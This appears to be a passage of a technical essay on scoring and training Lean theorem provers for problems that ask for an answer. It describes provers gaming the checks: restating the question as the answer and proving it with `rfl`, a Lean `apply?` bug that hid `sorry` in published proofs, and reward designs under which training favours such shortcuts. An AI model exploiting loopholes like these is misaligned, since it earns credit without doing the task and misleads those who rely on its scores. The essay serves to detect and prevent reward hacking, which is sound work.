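The third step is to look for terms taken from the question. A short program can list the names that occur in both the answer and the theorem, leaving out those used only to write numerals. If the answer is a set or a function, a shared name only means that the answer needs a closer look, but if it is a whole number, a shared name is enough to reject it.

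The answer should be compared with the reference only after those steps, because otherwise a count that Lean can evaluate might pass as equal to 24024. Finally, a person reads whatever answers the earlier steps have not settled. These will include most infinite families but should not include any whole numbers.

The table applies the steps to the plain numeral and to the count written with `Set.ncard`.

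| Step | Answer 24024 | Unevaluated count |
|---|---|---|
| Only the blank changed | Passes if the proof avoids `native_decide` | Passes, with `rfl` as the proof |
| Printed in full | A numeral with the standard instance | `Set.ncard` of a set of permutations |
| Terms from the question | None | `Set.ncard`, `Equiv.Perm`, `Even` |
| Comparison with 24024 | Identical | Different text, and `rfl` fails |
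| Left to read | Nothing | The question itself, so no credit |

### What "solved" has meant in published results

Scores on CombiBench alone come from at least three different tasks. In 2025, Liu tested models both with the answers given and without them, and the best model solved 7 of the 100 problems in each setting. DeepSeek reported results for DeepSeek-Prover-V2 the same year, with the answers given. *VERITAS*, in June 2026, left out the 45 fill-in problems, so its scores are out of 55. None of these choices is wrong, but readers can't compare the scores if they see only a percentage labeled CombiBench.

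Reported PutnamBench scores are much higher but have the same ambiguity. Moalla and colleagues report that their system h1, using GPT-5.5, solved 670 of the 672 problems in one run per problem. More than half of the problems ask for an answer, so it matters whether h1 received the answers. The paper's descriptions of the benchmark and of proof validation don't mention whether it did.

Indirect evidence suggests that the model was given the answers. Moalla and colleagues describe their comparison with Aleph, another prover tested on PutnamBench, as covering only "proof completion for fixed statements". They instructed the model to fill in only proofs and not to change any given definition. In a separate test on problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, they withheld the answers and explained this in detail.

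On the other hand, an evaluator can leave PutnamBench's answer slots blank, and the instructions also require the model to fill every `sorry` in the file. If the slots were blank, SafeVerify, which checked the proofs, would not have rejected an answer that merely restated the problem. A reader can conclude only that the answers were probably given.

On PutnamBench's website, Tsoukalas and colleagues ask for a paper or preprint that explains the method, but they don't specify whether the prover must find the answers. The leaderboard has had separate sections for provers that must find the answers and provers that are given them, so a result's section is better evidence of the task than its score. Logical Intelligence announces a score of 672 out of 672 on its *Aleph prover* page, but the headline also omits which task the prover was given.

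Requiring the prover to supply the answer can lower or raise its score. Having to find the answers lowered Discover and Prove's Putnam score by a few problems, but GPT-5.4 would have been credited with 142 solutions instead of 8 if nobody had checked its answers.

| Result | Benchmark | Answers | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best model in Liu's tests, 2025 | CombiBench | Given | 7 of 100 |
| Best model in Liu's tests, 2025 | CombiBench | Left open and checked | 7 of 100 |
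| Discover and Prove, 2026 | PutnamBench | Left open and checked | 36 of 660 |
| Enumerate–Conjecture–Prove, 2026 | PutnamBench, only problems that ask for an answer | Left open and checked | 17 of 346 |
| h1 with GPT-5.5, 2026 | PutnamBench | Not stated, probably given | 670 of 672 |

Most of the gap between the last row and the two above it comes from the proving, not the answers. Both earlier systems used Goedel-Prover-V2-32B, a much weaker prover, and gave it far less computation.

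### Faults that no answer check will find

A score can also be wrong when the task is clear. Ammanamanchi and colleagues audited 13 released versions of five Lean benchmarks, and their automatic checks raised 4,833 warnings. For 398 of these, Lean could certify the fault, for example by disproving the theorem or showing that its assumptions contradict each other. Several versions are copies of the same benchmark, so these totals are not error rates.

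One loophole in the evaluation itself was a bug in versions of Lean before 4.20.0. The `apply?` tactic, which searches for a usable theorem, could leave a hidden `sorry`. When this coincided with a certain type error, Lean dropped the theorem without warning and reported success. At least three published proofs by DeepSeek-Prover-V2 depended on this bug, including one for Problem B4 of the 2007 Putnam competition. That problem asks for the number of pairs of polynomials with certain properties. The theorem already contained the answer, 2ⁿ⁺¹, so even a valid proof would have counted only towards a score with answers given.

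The other loopholes are axioms in the problem file, which a solver can cite, and tactics that are too powerful for the task, such as `native_decide`. Ammanamanchi and colleagues recommend using patched versions of Lean, checking the axioms and recording the exact proofs.

Their classification of faults has no entry for answer slots, although CombiBench, one of the five benchmarks, has 45 of them. The closest entry covers statements that omit part of the problem. For example, Problem 6 of IMO 1983 asks for a proof of an inequality and the cases of equality, but some versions of miniF2F omit the second part. Problem 6 of IMO 1981 asks for the value of f(4, 1981), but miniF2F includes only a rule for getting from one value of f(4, y) to the next. A benchmark could pass all their checks and still accept every answer that restates the problem.

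Their advice to state problems with `proof_wanted` also does not carry over to answer slots. `proof_wanted` states a theorem without adding it to the file's usable facts, so no solver can cite the unproved statement. But an answer slot is a definition that the theorem refers to, so it has to exist before anyone fills it.

Faulty statements lower some scores and raise others. Ammanamanchi and colleagues corrected 20 problems with certified faults, none of which DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B or Kimina-Prover-8B had solved. After the corrections, DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B solved 3 and Kimina-Prover-8B solved 2. In ProofNet, a set of undergraduate problems, many of the faulty statements were too weak, and correcting them lowered the scores. The two effects can partly cancel, so a plausible total score is not evidence that the individual problems are sound.

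Corrections also change what a perfect score means. After its main run, h1 made eight more attempts at each of the two unsolved Putnam problems, using a later revision of the benchmark that had corrected at least one of them. It solved both, though one of them in only one of the eight attempts. Moalla and colleagues state that their total of 672 combines the original run with corrected statements. The extra attempts raised the estimated average cost per problem from $9.17 to $17.86.

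### What a report should state

Someone comparing two scores needs these facts about each:

- Whether the answers were given or left open, or whether the evaluators removed the problems that ask for one. If the score mixes problems with and without answers, each group needs its own count.
- The exact revision of the benchmark, the versions of Lean and Mathlib, and any statements corrected during the evaluation.
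- The program that checked the files, the axioms it allowed, and whether disproofs counted. When Moalla and colleagues excluded `native_decide` from another system's results, 35 accepted proofs across nine runs dropped out.
- For open answers, the rule or person that judged them, and whether the solver ever saw the reference answer.
- The number of submissions that Lean accepted but the answer check rejected.
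- The number of attempts per problem, and whether the cost covers failures. Logical Intelligence gives about $73.98 per solved problem for Aleph, while h1's $9.17 is an average over all problems, solved or not.

Publishing the submitted answers in a list, separately from the proofs, also helps. A proof can run to thousands of lines, but most answers fit on one line, so a reader who knows the competition can go through a few hundred in an afternoon.

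## Rewarding a model in training on these problems

Many provers learn partly through reinforcement learning. The model attempts each problem several times, a program scores the attempts, and training makes attempts like the high-scoring ones more frequent. If the score depends only on whether Lean accepts the file, an answer that restates the problem scores as high as one that solves it. This inflates benchmark results, and in training it should also make the model more likely to restate later problems.

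### Eight attempts at one problem

Suppose a model makes eight attempts at the permutation problem with the answer left open. One attempt gives 24024 and proves it. Three give the unevaluated count and prove it with `rfl`. The remaining four give 24024, but their proofs contain errors.

A common training method, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), compares each attempt with the others at the same problem:

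advantage = (reward − mean reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group

Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. If the reward is 1 for a file that Lean accepts and 0 otherwise, the mean and standard deviation are both 1/2, so the four accepted attempts each get an advantage of +1 and the four failures each get −1. Three of the four accepted attempts restate the question, so they receive three quarters of the positive signal.

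Now suppose a program also checks the answer, so that only the first attempt earns 1. The mean falls to 1/8 and the standard deviation to √(1/8 · 7/8), or about 0.33. The honest solution gets about +2.65, and the other seven attempts get about −0.38 each.

The answer check also makes a large difference for the honest attempts. Without it, the five attempts to prove 24024 have an average advantage of (1 − 4)/5 = −0.6, while restating gets +1. Training would therefore discourage the model from trying to solve the problem, even though one attempt succeeded. With the check, the honest attempts average about +0.23 and the restating ones −0.38.

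*Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean* (2026) explains the group mean as a baseline that adjusts to the difficulty of the problem, so that failed proofs get a heavier penalty on easier problems. Answers that restate the question make a hard problem look easy, which is why the honest failures get −1 instead of −0.38. If all eight attempts restate the question, every advantage is 0 and the model learns nothing more from the problem, even though the training log shows a 100% success rate.

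Other training methods have the same weakness. *Goedel-Prover-V2* (Lin, Tang and colleagues, 2025) leaves out the group normalization. Without that division, the advantages in the example become +0.5 and −0.5, but restatements still get three quarters of the positive signal. AlphaProof learns only from successful attempts, and three of the four successes in the example are restatements. Its scoring would also favor them, because Hubert and colleagues subtract 1 for every tactic to encourage short proofs, and `rfl` proves a restatement in a single tactic.

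### Four ways to set the reward

The simplest remedy is to train only on statements with the answer given. This leaves no slot for a smuggled answer, but the model gets no practice in finding an answer or expressing it in Lean. That practice matters because, in the 2025 experiments by Liu, Zheng and colleagues, most provers solved far fewer problems when they had to supply the answer than when it was given. It matters less if a separate language model will supply the answers. The trainer also needs to know the answers, or accept that some of the statements will be false.

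A trainer who leaves the answer slot open can require a match with the reference answer, but the reward must include this check explicitly. Liu, Zheng and colleagues, in their formal definition of problem solving, reward an agent once it has filled every blank and proved every goal. They compare the answer with a reference only when they evaluate models, so anyone who trained with that definition unchanged would reward answers that restate the problem.

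Errors in the comparison also affect training and scoring differently. If the comparison wrongly rejects the one honest solution in the example, all eight attempts get 0 and the problem provides no signal. If two attempts solve a problem and the comparison accepts only one, that one gets +2.65 and the other −0.38, so the model learns to prefer the reference answer's notation. This does little harm when the choice is between 1/2 and 10/20, but more when a problem has several correct answers and the reference lists only one.

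Wrongly accepted answers are worse. If one answer that merely restates the problem gets past the comparison, it and the genuine solution each get about +1.73, so half of the positive signal rewards the shortcut. On a benchmark, the same mistake makes the score wrong by one point, but a model in training will repeat whatever kind of answer was accepted.

The third option is to accept only literal values, such as whole numbers in digits. This requires no reference answer, and Lin and colleagues apply such a rule to their prover's new answers. But a correct answer then gets no reward if it is a set, a function or an expression with roots. The rule also accepts wrong numbers if the statement is loose, as in the problem about the 12 candies, so the model would be rewarded for finding faults in the translation.

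Finally, the trainer can drop problems whose answers are hard to check. Dropping every problem where the prover must supply the answer would cut miniF2F's test half from 244 problems to 50 and PutnamBench from 660 to 320. Dropping only those whose answers are hard to check would remove less data, but most of the dropped problems would have infinite families or unknown functions as answers, so the model would get little practice with either.

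A mix of two formats is probably the best compromise. When the answer is a whole number or a fraction, the trainer can leave the slot open and require an exact match in digits. For all other problems, the trainer can write the answer into the statement. This keeps every problem that has a known answer, and the reward doesn't depend on a program that judges whether two complicated expressions are equal.

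The difficulty filter should use whichever reward the trainer chooses. *Seed-Prover* (2025), on a ByteDance prover, excludes problems the model proves in more than a quarter of its attempts. Lin, Tang and colleagues keep problems with a success rate above 0 and up to 75%. In the example, Lean accepts half of the attempts, but only one in eight solves the problem. If the filter counts accepted files, the first rule discards this hard problem as too easy, while the second keeps it and training rewards the restatements.

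### What published provers train on

The best-known provers appear to have avoided the issue by training on fixed statements.

| Prover | Reward | Answer in the training statements |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaProof | −1 per tactic, learning only from successes | Written in, sometimes wrongly |
| Kimina-Prover | Whether Lean accepts the proof | Written in, according to Lin and colleagues |
| Seed-Prover | 1 for a proof, 0 otherwise, with a penalty for the wrong format | Written in, according to Lin and colleagues |
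| Seed-Prover 1.5 | 1 for a proof, −1 otherwise | Probably written in |
| Goedel-Prover-V2 | Whether Lean accepts the proof, with a penalty for excessive length | Written in, or the problem asks only for a proof |

AlphaProof is the best-documented case. Hubert and colleagues collected plausible answers along with the questions, and their translation system wrote these answers into the Lean statements. AlphaProof then had to prove or disprove each statement, with the direction chosen at random, so a problem with a wrong answer was still useful as something to disprove. This was good preparation for the 2024 IMO, where AlphaProof had to eliminate wrong candidates. Hubert and colleagues argue that even an inaccurate translation makes a useful exercise. That is reasonable for a fixed statement, but when the prover must fill in the answer, even an accurate translation can let it restate the question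 as the answer and prove it with `rfl`.

The evidence that Kimina-Prover received statements with the answer already included is indirect. Lin and colleagues write that provers trained with reinforcement learning receive such statements, and cite every prover in the table except Seed-Prover 1.5. Their own training data supports this, because they took it from NuminaMath-LEAN, a dataset they credit to Kimina-Prover's developers, and made their templates by cutting the answer out of each formal statement.

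*Seed-Prover* does not specify how its training statements handle answers. At the 2025 IMO, a different model proposed the answers before experts translated the problems, so the prover worked on fixed statements. *Seed-Prover 1.5* (2025) describes a prover that receives a formal goal known in advance, which suggests the same arrangement.

Lin, Tang and colleagues go further and generate new problems that have no answer to find. They prompt for problems of the form "Prove that", and their prompt for harder variants forbids "determine", "compute", "evaluate" and "find". The judge's examples for translations of existing problems conflict, since one approves a statement that includes the answer and another rejects a statement for including it.

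Training a prover on fixed statements does not prevent it from later restating the question as its answer. Goedel-Prover-V2 often does this when an evaluator leaves the answer for it to fill in, although it had little or no opportunity to earn reward that way in training.

### Partial credit

If the reward requires both a proof and a correct answer, many attempts earn nothing, so a trainer may want to give partial credit for either one alone. The table shows how the eight attempts score under four different rewards.

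| Reward | Honest solution (1) | Restating answer (3) | Right answer, failed proof (4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 for any accepted proof | +1 | +1 | −1 |
| 1 for a proof with a correct answer | +2.65 | −0.38 | −0.38 |
| The same, plus 0.5 for a proof whose answer fails the check | +1.98 | +0.54 | −0.90 |
| The same, plus 0.1 for a correct answer without a proof | +2.62 | −0.56 | −0.24 |

(Each of the last two rows adds one kind of credit to the second row.)

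Restating the question is the easiest way to earn credit for a proof with an unchecked answer, although that credit could also reward useful work, such as partly simplifying a condition. In the third row, restating answers still receive 45% of the positive signal. They would get a negative advantage only if the credit were below 0.2, and that threshold depends on the honest solution. In a group with no honest solution, any credit makes the restating answers the highest-scoring attempts.

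Credit for a correct answer without a proof works better here, because it ranks honest failures above restatements. It can go wrong when no attempt in the group finds a proof. If four of eight attempts have the right answer, a credit of 0.1 produces advantages of +1 and −1, just as a credit of 1 would, because dividing by the standard deviation removes the scale. On the hardest problems, the model would learn to write the right answer above a broken proof. Without the division, the advantages are only +0.05 and −0.05. If all eight attempts have the right answer and none has a proof, the credit cancels out, which will happen often with models that already find most answers.

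Rewards for individual steps don't solve the problem either. *Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean* combines a reward for the whole proof with rewards for its tactics. If the answer just restates the problem, `rfl` is a valid tactic and finishes the proof, so the model would receive both rewards.

There is also little evidence that elaborate rewards help. *Leanabell-Prover-V2* (2025) reports that a plain success-or-failure reward raised a 7-billion-parameter version of Kimina-Prover from 63.1% to 68.4%. Adding a reward based on the number of tactics helped slightly, while rewards for using powerful tactics or making progress on the goals did slightly worse than the plain reward.

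*Seed-Prover 1.5* describes a second model that breaks a problem into smaller claims. This model gets +1 if it produces at least three claims, Lean accepts the overall structure and a language model rates the plan at 0.7 or higher. Otherwise it gets −1. A trainer could likewise require both the proof and the answer to pass, with no partial credit for only one.

### Does training increase restating answers?

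Nobody seems to have published a measurement of this. Lin and colleagues write that the shortcut causes reward hacking, where a model earns reward without doing the intended task, but they report no experiment showing it. Ammanamanchi and colleagues predict more broadly that provers trained with reinforcement learning will exploit any loophole that raises their reward, and they recommend the strictest available verification during training. Their evidence is the `apply?` bug, which did not involve answer slots, and the few finished proofs that depended on it cannot show whether training made the exploit more frequent.

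The prediction is still well founded, because reinforcement learning amplifies what a model already does, and current provers already give answers that restate the question. In tests by Sun and colleagues, nearly all the Putnam answers that Lean accepted from Goedel-Prover-V2-32B used forbidden constants. If a trainer started from this model and rewarded every accepted file, more than nine tenths of the rewarded answers would be suspect at the start.

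The closest measurement comes from Lin and colleagues, who study loose statements and give a prover extra reward for proving two values at once. Their smaller base model found two provable values for 0.7% of the test statements before this training and 4.0% after it. Most of that increase came from better proving in general, since the share of statements with any accepted value rose from 8.1% to 35.8%. Leanstral 1.5, a much larger prover without this training, allows a fairer comparison. Under the same settings, Leanstral had a value accepted for 34.0% of the statements and the trained prover for 35.7%, but Leanstral found two values for only 1.9% and the trained prover for 2.7%. Lin and colleagues attribute the difference to their training. The two provers differ in other ways too, so this is modest evidence that the reward made the prover find two values more often.

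A direct test could train two copies of a small prover on the same open problems, rewarding one for accepted files and the other only for accepted files with correct answers. During training, it would count how many of each copy's answers to new problems just restate the problem. The test would not need a large budget. Lin and colleagues trained for 200 steps with 180 problems per step and eight attempts per problem, and that total of 288,000 attempts would probably be enough to show a large effect.

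### What to log during training

The usual curve of accepted proofs cannot reveal smuggling. In *Seed-Prover 1.5*, the success rate on training problems rose from about 50% to nearly 90% in just over 1,000 steps. The score on 200 Putnam problems rose as well, which is good evidence of progress if the statements were fixed. With open and unchecked slots, a model that was learning to restate questions could produce both curves. A trainer who leaves slots open should therefore record:

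- The share of accepted proofs whose answer fails the comparison, at every step and separately for numbers, sets and functions.
- How many of these rejected answers a person would have accepted, judged from a random sample. Without this, a rise could come from the model's shortcuts or from an overly strict comparison.
- The success rate on the same problems with the answer given and left open. If Lean accepts more files when the answer is open, the model is probably choosing answers that make the theorem easier.
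- The number of problems on which every attempt got the same reward, with complete success and complete failure counted separately.
- The share of accepted proofs that consist of a single tactic. Total length is a poor substitute, because honest training can shorten outputs too: in *Seed-Prover 1.5* the average fell from about 28,000 tokens to 17,000.
- The verdict of a second answer check that plays no part in the reward, such as a list of permitted functions alongside a comparison with the reference. If the two checks increasingly disagree, the model may be learning to get past the one that pays.
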